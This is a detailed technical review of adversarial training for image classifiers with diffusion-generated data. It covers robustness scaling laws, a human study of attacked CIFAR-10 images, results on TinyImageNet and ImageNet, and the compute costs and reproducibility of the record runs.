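The predicted ceiling of about 83% for today's best images is more reliable than the 90% for perfect images, but both are far outside the range of the experiments. The formula predicts a loss of about 0.73 for the best of the fitted runs, while the 90% ceiling corresponds to a loss of 0.48. The linear relationship between loss and accuracy also can't hold indefinitely, because it would give accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34.

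The three approaches' predictions also differ more at large budgets than Bartoldson and colleagues' summary suggests. For 10²⁵ FLOPs and PFGM++ images, the predicted losses are 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which the same line converts to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. Approach 1 is the outlier because it uses a pure power law with no lower limit on the loss. For perfect images, Approach 3 gives a maximum accuracy of about 87%, three points below the more widely quoted 90%.

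The predictions about FID are also uncertain. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, so the prediction for an FID of zero depends on the chosen formula. Five of the seven image sources were the same EDM network with different numbers of sampling steps, so the fit mostly measures the harm from using fewer steps. If a new generator improves FID in some other way, robust accuracy might rise by more or less than the formula predicts. The formula also omits label accuracy, which affected robust accuracy in earlier experiments.

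### People and the images that fool the classifier

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated this using the 2,629 test images that their record-setting classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions, with no time limit, and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then classified the original versions.

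On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, around 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, about 7% of the test set, counted as invalid. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the classifier. One attacked horse, for instance, looks like a dog. The others show nothing that people could clearly recognise. Without the invalid images, the classifier's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human average rises to 96.46%.

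This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8 levels per pixel value never changes the true label. A classifier that calls the altered horse a dog may be giving the better answer, but AutoAttack counts it as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the test and designing attacks that preserve the label. The problem can also affect training. When they applied the weaker ten-step training attack to the same horse, the result looked like a cross between a horse and a dog, yet adversarial training would still label it "horse".

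The human average of 90% is only a rough estimate. It comes from only three people, all from the same team, and it probably overstates human accuracy because it assumes that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. Not all of their errors were due to the attack, since they also misclassified about 11% of the originals, which are tiny, blurry pictures. Their error rate was 25 points higher on the attacked versions, which amounts to about 660 images, so the attack explains human errors on between 6% and 7% of the test set.

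The attack was also designed to fool a classifier rather than a person, so the human figures don't show how people would do against an attack aimed at human vision, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Such an attack might make many more images invalid within the same limit. The human average of 90.46% is suggestively close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%, but both numbers are uncertain and the match could easily be a coincidence.

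Some evidence from another dataset supports the claim that invalid images exist. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier under the same 8/255 limit. Successful attacks quite often changed what people saw as well. Human observers overwhelmingly mistook an altered image of a house for a road, and consistently mistook one of the sea for a mountain. These observations are preliminary and concern one unusual classifier.

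Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take a different view. Their premise is that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, though they don't appear to have tested this with participants. In their experiments, they altered random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class vary substantially in only about ten. Across 18 networks, the number of directions tended to be lower for the more robust ones, but even the most robust were very far from human perception.

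The two findings are compatible. An attack on a robust classifier may change a photograph of a horse so that people, too, see a dog, while the same classifier confidently labels noise as a cat where people see nothing. A classifier that matched the human average on AutoAttack's images might therefore still classify other images differently from people.

### An earlier and more pessimistic law

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already fitted a simpler law to 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers. (Kailkhura is an author of both papers.) They trained four sizes of WideResNet, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the training length. Some runs used the million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues had released, and the others used only CIFAR-10's own images.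 They divided the range of computation into 19 intervals, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

With this exponent, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, for example raising it from 60% to 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts larger gains, partly because their extra computation could go into new images. In Debenedetti and colleagues' earlier study, no run had more than one million generated images, so the extra computation went into larger classifiers, more attack steps and further passes over the same data. They also found that accuracy scaled considerably better with generated images than without them. Their law fits less closely, with an R² of 0.76, and its exponent is rounded to 0.01, so the gains it predicts are imprecise.

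Their best classifier reached only 60.14%. With the settings that Gowal and colleagues had used to reach 63.58%, they got 59.92%, even after checking their implementation against the published code. They suspect the original result depends on small details of the training setup. A law fitted to runs that fall several points short of published results may also underestimate the benefit of computation.

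Their analysis of which choices matter is more useful. They trained a statistical model to predict a run's robust accuracy from its settings, and the most predictive settings were the use of generated images, the loss and the number of classifier parameters. Robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and weight averaging in runs without generated images, but these choices mattered less and classifier size mattered more in runs with them. This agrees with the later finding that improved losses help less when generated images are available.

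Both studies hold the attack fixed while the defender's compute grows. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites them as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution in computer vision, and points out that many attacks also improve with more computation. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could lower the whole curve, and a law fitted to one attack can't predict by how much.

### Evidence since 2024

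Nobody seems to have refitted Bartoldson and colleagues' law with newer classifiers or generators, but later results suggest that its constants depend on the type of network. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer ViT-B/2 was 0.6 points more robust than WRN-70-16 after equally long training on the same generated images. Their larger ViT-L/2 also beat WRN-94-16 after processing the same number of images (500 million, counting repeats), even though it had far fewer distinct ones.

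That comparison also raises doubts about measuring data only by the number of images seen once. ViT-L/2 was trained on each generated image about nine times and still did better. Repeats may be nearly as useful as new images up to about nine passes, or the transformer may be good enough to make up for the repetition.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* suggests that image quality may not be the most essential reason why generated images help, and mentions earlier evidence that these images are easier to classify than real ones. Huang and co-authors leave this idea for future work. It doesn't contradict the measured effect of FID, but it is another reason not to assume that a generator with a lower FID will produce the predicted gain.

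Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied scale in a very different setting. They tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against attacks that make visible changes, such as geometric masks, corruptions and shifts in artistic style. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

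These numbers can't be used to test the CIFAR-10 law, because the attacks had no limit on the size of the change and the models were not usually trained adversarially. They are consistent with it on the importance of data quality, though. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues also found no human ceiling like the one on CIFAR-10. Their six participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength of the mask attack, so the models' errors in that test can't be explained by images losing their meaning.

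## Results on TinyImageNet, ImageNet and other higher-resolution images

Generated images have helped much less on images larger than CIFAR's 32-by-32 pixels when the generator and the classifier train only on the same photographs. The largest gain on TinyImageNet came from a generator trained on extra photographs. On ImageNet, the clearest gains came with classifiers pretrained on other photographs.

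### TinyImageNet with two kinds of generator

TinyImageNet's images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR's, and each of its 200 classes has 500 training images. The table gives results for a WRN-28-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model with ε = 8/255. Every row except the first uses one million generated images. The first and third rows come from Gowal and colleagues, and the other two come from Wang and colleagues.

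| Generator | Generator's training set | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 51.56 | 21.56 | – |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 53.62 | 23.40 | 1.84 |
| DDPM | ImageNet | 60.95 | 26.66 | 5.10 |
| EDM | ImageNet | 65.19 | 31.30 | 9.74 |

For the second row, Wang and colleagues trained an EDM on TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images. For the last row, they used a network that Karras and colleagues had trained on all of ImageNet, and generated images only for TinyImageNet's 200 classes.

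The 1.84-point gain measures how much more a generator can get out of the same 100,000 images, while the 9.74-point gain measures how well it can transfer knowledge from a larger collection. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, which has about 1,300 photographs for most classes. The ImageNet generator was therefore trained on roughly 800 more photographs of each TinyImageNet class than the classifier was, along with 800 classes that TinyImageNet leaves out, and its images pass on some of that information. Only the smaller gain is comparable with the CIFAR records, and Wang and colleagues list TinyImageNet as their one exception to avoiding external data.

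A useful control for the larger gain would be to skip the generator and train the classifier on the other 160,000 or so ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. If that worked as well, the generator would only be an indirect way of using more real data. It would also be worth checking whether the ImageNet generator was trained on any photographs in TinyImageNet's test set, since TinyImageNet is drawn from ImageNet.

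The extra photographs may not account for all of the 7.9-point difference between the two EDM results. The generators also came from different training runs, and the classifiers trained with different shares of real images (40% and 20%).

The two ImageNet generators allow a fairer comparison of image quality, because both used external data. Replacing DDPM with EDM raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and clean accuracy by 4.2. Wang and colleagues also report using a smaller batch and half as many epochs. The difference in epochs is doubtful, because they list 800 for the DDPM run, while Gowal and colleagues give 400 as their standard.

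It's harder to say why the generator trained on TinyImageNet alone helped so little. The higher resolution is a plausible cause, because the generator has to learn four times as many pixel values per picture. The number of images per class can't be the whole reason, since CIFAR-100 also has 500. On CIFAR-100, with one million EDM images and the same length of training, WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 35.65%, about seven points more than Gowal and colleagues got with the same network and no generated images. Wang and colleagues report FIDs only for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, so their FIDs don't show how good the TinyImageNet generator was.

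The method could probably exceed 23.40% on TinyImageNet, where the experiments used at most one million images and 400 epochs. On CIFAR-100, generating more images and training longer added another 3.2 points for the same network.

### The first ImageNet experiment

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image, 49 times as many as for CIFAR. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, half the CIFAR limit, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable.

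Gowal and colleagues added five million images from a DDPM trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They used weight averaging, batches of 1,024 images, 80% of them real, and Mądry's objective instead of TRADES. Their main classifier was ResNet-152, and they repeated the experiment with the smaller ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Epochs | Clean, without → with generated images (%) | Robust, without → with generated images (%) | Robust gain (points) |
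|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 64.79 → 66.09 | 40.04 → 42.31 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 68.74 → 68.78 | 44.44 → 45.30 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.40 → 67.84 | 42.57 → 42.75 | 0.18 |

The main result is a gain of 0.86 points after 200 epochs, which is about 430 of the 50,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, a DDPM had added 6.3 points. The 0.18-point difference for ResNet-50 is too small to count as a gain, as Gowal and colleagues acknowledge.

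### Possible reasons for the small gain

The ImageNet results suggest that too little training is not the explanation, although large generated sets helped on CIFAR-10 only in long runs. When the training length doubled on ImageNet, the gain from generated images fell from 2.27 to 0.86 points. Runs of many hundreds of epochs might still reverse the trend, but nothing here suggests that they would.

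The same runs give some support to the idea that ImageNet already has enough real images. Without generated images, ResNet-152 gained 4.4 points from the second hundred epochs, whereas doubling the training on CIFAR-10 had lowered the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points. So at 100 epochs the ImageNet classifier was limited more by training length than by data, and there was no late decline in accuracy for generated images to prevent.

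Whether ImageNet has enough training images depends partly on its number of classes. It has 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 times as many classes, so about a quarter as many images per class. Rice and colleagues, using a different training schedule, found that ImageNet classifiers can also overfit severely.

The generated set was about four times the size of ImageNet. The same ratio had been enough to add 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, with 200,000 EDM images, so the set was not simply too small relative to the real one. However, generated images made up 70% of each CIFAR-10 batch, compared with 20% on ImageNet. If the best share of real images for ImageNet is well below 80%, the experiment understated how much the generated images could help.

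Wrong labels probably explain only part of the shortfall. A labelling classifier or a class-conditional generator will make more mistakes with 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds or objects, than with ten. But in Gowal's labelling experiment on CIFAR-10, more than half the gain remained when a quarter of the generated images had wrong labels. On ImageNet, where only a fifth of each batch was generated, the same error rate would leave about 5% of the training images mislabelled.

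The remaining possible explanations are the generator and the classifier. A 256-by-256 picture of one of 1,000 kinds of object is far harder to generate convincingly than a CIFAR image, and diffusion models were still at an early stage in 2021. The 0.7-point difference between the two ResNets also fits the theory of Gowal and colleagues that a classifier needs more capacity to benefit from an imperfect generator, but a difference that small between only two networks is weak evidence. The most informative test would be to rerun the ResNet-152 experiment with images from a current generator, keeping the real data, the classes and the classifier the same.

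### ImageNet with a newer generator

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* comes closest to such a test, though Huang, Chen and Lin changed the classifiers as well. They generated four million 256-by-256 images with LightningDiT and trained two classifiers of similar size, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

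Both started from the weights of DINOv3, a 2025 family of vision models that learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled images. Huang and colleagues then trained all the weights adversarially for 100 epochs, using TRADES with β = 10 and only three attack steps. In half of the runs they added representation alignment, which trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features, in this case LightningDiT's.

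The table gives averages over three runs. The classifiers trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so the last column measures robustness to an attack they had not trained on.

| Classifier | Additions | Clean (%) | Robust, ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | Robust, ℓ2, ε = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
| ConvNeXt-B | alignment | 74.53 | 51.77 | 44.65 |
| ConvNeXt-B | generated images | 74.40 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
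| ConvNeXt-B | both | 76.30 | 56.42 | 47.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | alignment | 76.23 | 52.95 | 55.41 |
| ViT-B/16 | generated images | 74.67 | 54.88 | 50.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | both | 76.86 | 55.53 | 55.81 |

Generated images alone added 4.9 points of robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B/16. The standard deviations are below half a point, so chance can't account for these gains. They are several times larger than the 0.86-point gain from 2021, despite slightly fewer generated images and the same real ones. Generated images can therefore still help when a million real photographs are available, even if the classifier starts from weights learned from far more real images than that.

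A better generator is the most obvious explanation, but the two experiments also used different classifiers, losses, optimisers and starting weights. Pre-training might make generated images more useful, for instance by giving the network features that are less affected by flaws in those images.

In the table, generated images lowered ViT-B/16's robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 2.5 points but raised ConvNeXt-B's by 3.5. The ViT-B/16 figure varied by about a point between runs, so the drop is probably real. Generated images can apparently make a classifier more robust to the attack used in training but less robust to another.

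### What alignment and pre-training add

Alignment more than reversed the drop under ℓ2 and improved every figure in the table. Adding generated images reduced its benefit less than on CIFAR-10, where the benefit fell from 2.4 points to less than one. For ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, alignment added 2.4 points of ℓ∞ robustness without generated images and 2.1 with them. For ViT-B/16, it added 1.3 points without them and 0.65 with them. Four million generated images are only about three for each real one, so they may leave more room for alignment to help than the huge sets used on CIFAR-10 do.

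Two channels in LightningDiT's features had abnormally large activations that overwhelmed the others, and Huang and colleagues had to suppress them before alignment worked well. On ImageNet, the method lengthens training by about 13%.

They also tried taking the features from three other vision models, DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, instead of the diffusion model. Training collapsed within a few epochs every time, even after they cut the weight of the alignment term from 1.2 to 0.1. This is striking because DINOv3's weights were a good starting point for the same classifiers. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models' features aren't stable when the image changes because the models never learned to remove noise. This is plausible and agrees with their CIFAR-10 finding that the denoising task matters. But collapse is so drastic that an incompatibility in the training setup could also be responsible.

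To separate the effect of pre-training, Huang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 from random weights:

| Starting weights | Clean, without → with alignment (%) | Robust, without → with alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| random | 70.69 → 73.77 | 48.06 → 50.24 |
| DINOv3 | 74.67 → 76.86 | 54.88 → 55.53 |

The network in the DINOv3 row was trained with generated images, and those started from random weights presumably were too. If so, pre-training raised ViT-B/16's robust accuracy by 6.8 points, about twice the gain from generated images. Alignment narrowed the gap between the two networks, adding 2.2 points without pre-training and 0.65 with it.

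Huang and colleagues also examined the ImageNet classifiers with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a classifier's internal activations from only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. The rebuilt activations were more accurate for classifiers trained with generated images and alignment, which suggests that these classifiers' features overlap less. Some researchers think attacks exploit overlapping features, so less overlap might help explain the added robustness. It could equally be a side effect, because the experiment didn't vary overlap independently.

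### Architecture and real images from the web

Most progress on ImageNet has come from sources other than generated images, including the choice of network and training scheme. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared ConvNeXts with vision transformers and found that seemingly minor changes had a large effect on robustness. The most important change was to the first stage of the network, which usually cuts the image into separate patches in a single step. Replacing it with a short series of convolutions made the classifiers more robust.

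A much larger jump came from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with about one billion parameters, ViT-g/14, on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion real images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, keeps the cost manageable by splitting training into two stages:

- a light first stage, which processes billions of images at only 84 by 84 pixels, about one seventh of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image;
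- an intensive second stage with far fewer images, 38.4 million at 224 by 224 pixels and then 6.4 million at 336 by 336.

AdvXL reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞, the latter 11.4 points above the previous record. This implies that the previous record was about 59.6%, which was already higher than the robust accuracy of Huang and colleagues' best classifier in 2026, although their classifiers are less than a tenth of the size of ViT-g/14. AdvXL also beat the previous ℓ2 and ℓ1 records by 14.2 and 12.9 points, despite training only against ℓ∞ attacks.

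AdvXL enlarged the classifier and the dataset together and included no generated set of the same size, so it doesn't show that real images are better than generated ones. It shows why there has been less pressure to use generated images on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, generated images replaced a withdrawn collection of photographs and didn't count as extra data. For ImageNet, billions of similar photographs are available to anyone who has the compute to train on them and is willing to use external data.

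### Generated images at the scale of the record

At least one group has since reported a similar score with generated images. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) increased the amount of synthetic data and the size of the classifier together, and report 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. They say earlier attempts with synthetic data brought limited improvements, which fairly describes the 2021 result.

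Assuming the usual limit of 4/255, their score is half a point above AdvXL's. A lead that small is weak evidence of which approach is better, but 71% is far above any score in the earlier ImageNet experiments with generated images. They credit both synthetic data and classifier size, so the whole score can't be attributed to the images. Given the experience with DINOv3, the first question about any such result is how many real photographs the classifier and the generator had already been trained on.

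Their training loss also began to oscillate, which led to overfitting, a problem that large generated sets had largely removed on CIFAR-10. They had to develop ways to limit it. Long training with generated images may therefore not automatically be as stable on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

There seems to be little comparable work on medical scans or other specialised high-resolution images, or on robust classifiers trained with images from text-to-image models. Specialised fields would benefit most from a generator that needs only their own data, because they can't collect a billion similar images from the web. The nearest evidence for them is the 1.84-point gain from the generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, which is modest for a million images. A text-to-image model might do better, but it brings in external data and may have been trained on few images of the kind required.

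## Compute cost and reproducibility

Training the 2023 record classifier for CIFAR-10 took about 2,650 GPU-hours, and the 2024 record took roughly seven times as much computation to gain three points of robust accuracy. Most of the computation goes into attacking the images during training rather than generating them. Other researchers can easily check the published scores, because much of the code and many of the images and classifiers are public. Repeating the training takes far more computation, and most records come from a single run.

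### The cost of one training step

A convenient unit of compute is the forward pass, which runs one image through the classifier once. An ordinary training step uses one forward pass and one backward pass per image. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. An ordinary training step therefore takes as much compute as about three forward passes per image.

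With TRADES and PGD-10, Bartoldson and colleagues measured a cost of 27 forward passes per image:

| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Predictions for the clean image, which the attack tries to move away from | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with one forward and one backward pass | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and attacked images, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of predictions, to update the weights | 4 |
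| Total | 27 |

The backward pass in an attack step takes as much compute as one forward pass, because the attack changes the image and doesn't need gradients for the weights. The final backward pass takes as much as four, because it covers two images and needs the weight gradients too. Each step of adversarial training therefore takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes, 21 of them for the attack, which is about nine times the compute of an ordinary training step. Using the same clean predictions for the attack and the loss could save one pass.

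The same count gives 2K + 7 forward passes for an attack with K steps. Wang and colleagues also run PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images after every epoch to find the best version of the classifier. This adds about 83,000 forward passes, or 6% of the 1.35 million in a CIFAR epoch.

Adding generated images does not change the compute needed per epoch. The extra compute goes to generating the images, which is done once, and to training for longer, which the added images make worthwhile.

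### GPU-hours and storage for the 2023 recipe

Wang and colleagues used Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. They report the time per epoch and the time to generate five million images, but no totals. The last column is calculated from their times.

| Task | GPUs | Reported time | Calculated total (A100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 50 million images with 20 steps | 4 | 10.92 hours per 5 million | 440 |
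| Training WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs | 4 | 3.45 minutes per epoch | 550 |
| Training WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs | 8 | 9.93 minutes per epoch | 2,650 |

The WRN-70-16 run takes almost 14 days on eight GPUs, and the WRN-28-10 run takes almost six days on four. Generating 50 million images adds about a sixth to the GPU time of the larger run. The best WRN-28-10 used only 20 million images, which take about 175 A100-hours to generate, or a third of the GPU time used to train it.

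Image generation takes a larger share of the total compute in small experiments. The filtered set of one million images required generating five million, which takes about 44 A100-hours. Training a WRN-28-10 on the filtered set for 400 epochs takes about 92 A100-hours, assuming the smaller batches used in this run don't change the time per epoch.

The generation time is less certain than the training time. The paper reports that an older diffusion network generated five million images in 3.62 hours with 20 Heun steps, about a third of the time EDM took. It doesn't explain the difference or state how many GPUs the older network used.

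These totals leave out AutoAttack evaluations, failed runs and the training of the diffusion models. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model that Karras and colleagues had already trained, but they had to train their own for CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

Storage is a smaller problem. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so 50 million of them take about 154 GB, and the 300 million used for the 2024 record take about 920 GB. The four million ImageNet-sized images in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* would take about 790 GB uncompressed, five times as much as the 50 million CIFAR images.

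### The cost of the 2024 record

The record run by Bartoldson and colleagues took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, almost seven times the 2.1 × 10²⁰ of the 2023 record, according to their FLOPs formula.

WRN-82-8 achieved 0.9 points of the three-point gain on the 2023 training budget, which leaves about 2.1 points for the sevenfold increase in computation. RobustBench ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, regardless of how much computation their training used, so a higher rank can reflect a better method, a bigger budget or both. Comparing classifiers trained on equal budgets, as with WRN-82-8, is a fairer way to judge a new method.

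By the same formula, each A100 in Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 run performed about 22 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 2024 record run would take about 18,000 A100-hours, or three months on eight A100s. Generating the run's 300 million images would add about 2,600 A100-hours if the other two generators were as fast as EDM. The experiments in the 2024 study together took more than 10²² operations, at least seven times as many as the record run alone.

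Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take 10³⁰ operations, about 700 million times the computation of their record run. Their figure of 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs implies about 420 trillion operations per second for each GPU, 19 times the speed of the A100s in the 2023 run. The practical gain from newer GPUs so far looks much smaller. Huang and colleagues report around two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100s, the A100's successor, compared with 3.45 minutes for WRN-28-10 on four A100s. So 3,000 years is probably a large underestimate for real training, although an extrapolation this long is very uncertain.

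### Smaller classifiers and shorter training

The next table compares the compute used to train several CIFAR-10 classifiers from Wang and colleagues. The A100-hours are calculated from their times per epoch and exclude image generation.

| Classifier | Generated images | Epochs | Training (A100-hours) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 400 | 90 | 63.69 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 800 | 180 | 65.66 |
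| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 1,600 | 370 | 67.14 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 550 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 530 | 65.54 |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 800 | 1,060 | 67.92 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 2,650 | 70.69 |

(The first two WRN-70-16 runs used batches of 512, while the reported time is for batches of 1,024, so they may have taken somewhat longer.)

With about 540 A100-hours of training, the small network (WRN-28-10) trained for 2,400 epochs is 1.8 points more robust than the large one trained for 400. The small network also had more images and larger batches, but a short run would have gained little from the extra images. Someone with a few hundred GPU-hours should therefore choose WRN-28-10 and train it for longer. Stopping at 1,600 epochs uses a third less compute and loses only 0.17 points. The large network is worth training only with 1,000 GPU-hours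 or more, and even at 1,060 hours it is just 0.6 points ahead of the best WRN-28-10.

For a classifier that will process many images, compute per prediction may matter more than training compute. WRN-82-8 needs about 70% fewer operations per prediction than the 2023 record classifier.

### Fewer attack steps and cheaper images

The attack takes up most of each training step, so the most obvious way to save computation is to use fewer attack steps. By the count above, a training step with three attack steps takes 13 forward passes instead of 27, and one with a single attack step takes nine. Training would take about half as long with three attack steps and a third as long with one.

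Huang and colleagues use three attack steps on ImageNet, which they describe as common practice there. The perturbation limit is half as large as on CIFAR, so three steps may search the allowed perturbations more thoroughly. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compare different numbers of steps on CIFAR with generated images, so their results don't show how much robust accuracy would be lost with fewer steps. In the 320 runs of Debenedetti and colleagues, the number of attack steps was not among the three settings that best predicted robust accuracy, which weakly suggests that the loss might be modest.

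Single-step training carries a more serious risk called catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. Detecting this requires testing the classifier regularly with a stronger attack.

Downloading a released image set saves all the compute needed for generation without lowering robust accuracy. Generating the images with fewer sampling steps saves less. Using 10 steps instead of 20 cuts generation time from 10.92 to 5.37 hours per five million images and lowers robust accuracy by about half a point in a 400-epoch run. For 50 million images, this saves about 220 A100-hours, or 7% of the combined compute for generating the images and training WRN-70-16. Using five steps would save about 330 A100-hours, but it lowered robust accuracy by more than five points, which is too large a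 loss for the compute saved.

### Starting from released networks

Starting from a network that someone else has trained also saves computation. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues got much better robust accuracy from DINOv3's released weights than from random weights. They report 20 minutes per epoch on four H100s, so 100 epochs take about 130 GPU-hours. By the same calculation, their longest CIFAR-10 run with WRN-28-10 took about 320 GPU-hours, although CIFAR images are tiny. Good starting weights and only three attack steps probably explain why such a short ImageNet run works well. The 130 GPU-hours don't include the computation used to train DINOv3 itself.

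A released robust CIFAR classifier might be a similarly good starting point, for example for training with a new loss, but neither group tested this on CIFAR. A test would need to compare the new loss with continued training on the old one, since longer training alone raises robust accuracy when generated images are plentiful.

Training only a small classifier on frozen diffusion features, as Yagoda and colleagues did, is much cheaper but has not produced comparable robustness.

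Diffusion models can also defend a classifier without adversarial training. In adversarial purification, a diffusion model removes the attacker's perturbation from each image before classification. Wang and colleagues put the extra computation for each prediction at at least tens of times that of a normal prediction. Attacks designed for the method can also exploit weaknesses in its random sampling. Adversarial training on generated images takes more computation during training, but the finished classifier needs only one forward pass per image.

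### Public code, images and classifiers

Nearly everything needed to repeat the 2023 recipe on CIFAR-10 is public. Wang and colleagues released their code and sets of one million, 20 million and 50 million generated images. They also released one million CIFAR-100 images and the EDM network that generated them. Huang and colleagues used these images for their own classifiers and also published their code.

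According to Huang and colleagues, the code and images from the 2023 work are under the permissive MIT licence, but the EDM network for CIFAR-10 is under a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. A company would need to find out whether this restriction also applies to images made with the network.

The earlier DDPM work is also fairly easy to build on. DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory behind the papers of Gowal and Rebuffi, provides training code and the DDPM-generated images in its *adversarial robustness* repository. It withheld the photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images that Gowal and co-authors had used in 2020, because it had not yet checked them all for offensive content, and offered the generated images as a substitute. Results that depend on those photographs are therefore harder to repeat exactly than later results that use generated images.

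Bartoldson and colleagues published the official code for *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), which set that year's record. The code extends that of Wang and colleagues and can also fit the scaling laws. Bartoldson's group also put part of its human study online as a quiz so that others can add to the study's estimate, which came from three people. Other groups have modified and attacked the record classifier, so its weights are evidently available too. Repeating its training would still take more compute than most university groups have.

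### JAX and PyTorch versions

DeepMind's training program uses JAX, a library for numerical computing and machine learning. DeepMind did not release a version for PyTorch, another library that many researchers use. Its repository refers PyTorch users to Rahul Rade's *Adversarial Robustness* (user name imrahulr), an unofficial implementation of two of the DeepMind papers. Wang and colleagues built on Rade's code to set the 2023 record, and Bartoldson and colleagues built on Wang's code to set the 2024 record.

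This adds another difference between the DDPM and EDM results. Two programs that follow the same written recipe can still differ in details such as weight initialization or batch processing, so some of the 3.2-point gap between the matching 800-epoch WRN-28-10 runs with DDPM and EDM images could come from the software.

Training a WRN-28-10 on DeepMind's released DDPM images with Wang et al.'s code would show more clearly how much the better generator helped. A run of 800 epochs would take only about 180 A100-hours.

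### Run-to-run variation

Scores for finished classifiers are highly reproducible. DeepMind released its best classifiers in both JAX and PyTorch formats. For the 2020 classifier trained with photographs, *adversarial robustness* lists 65.88% robust accuracy and RobustBench lists 65.87%, a difference of one test image.

Repeating the training adds more variation. Wang and colleagues trained a model five times and got a robust accuracy of 63.35 ± 0.12% and a clean accuracy of 91.12 ± 0.15%. Those five short runs took roughly 460 A100-hours by the estimate above, while training the record WRN-70-16 five times would take about 13,000.

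If the results follow a normal distribution, five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.34 points for the true standard deviation of robust accuracy. If the true value is near the upper end, chance could easily explain many of the small differences between settings in these papers.

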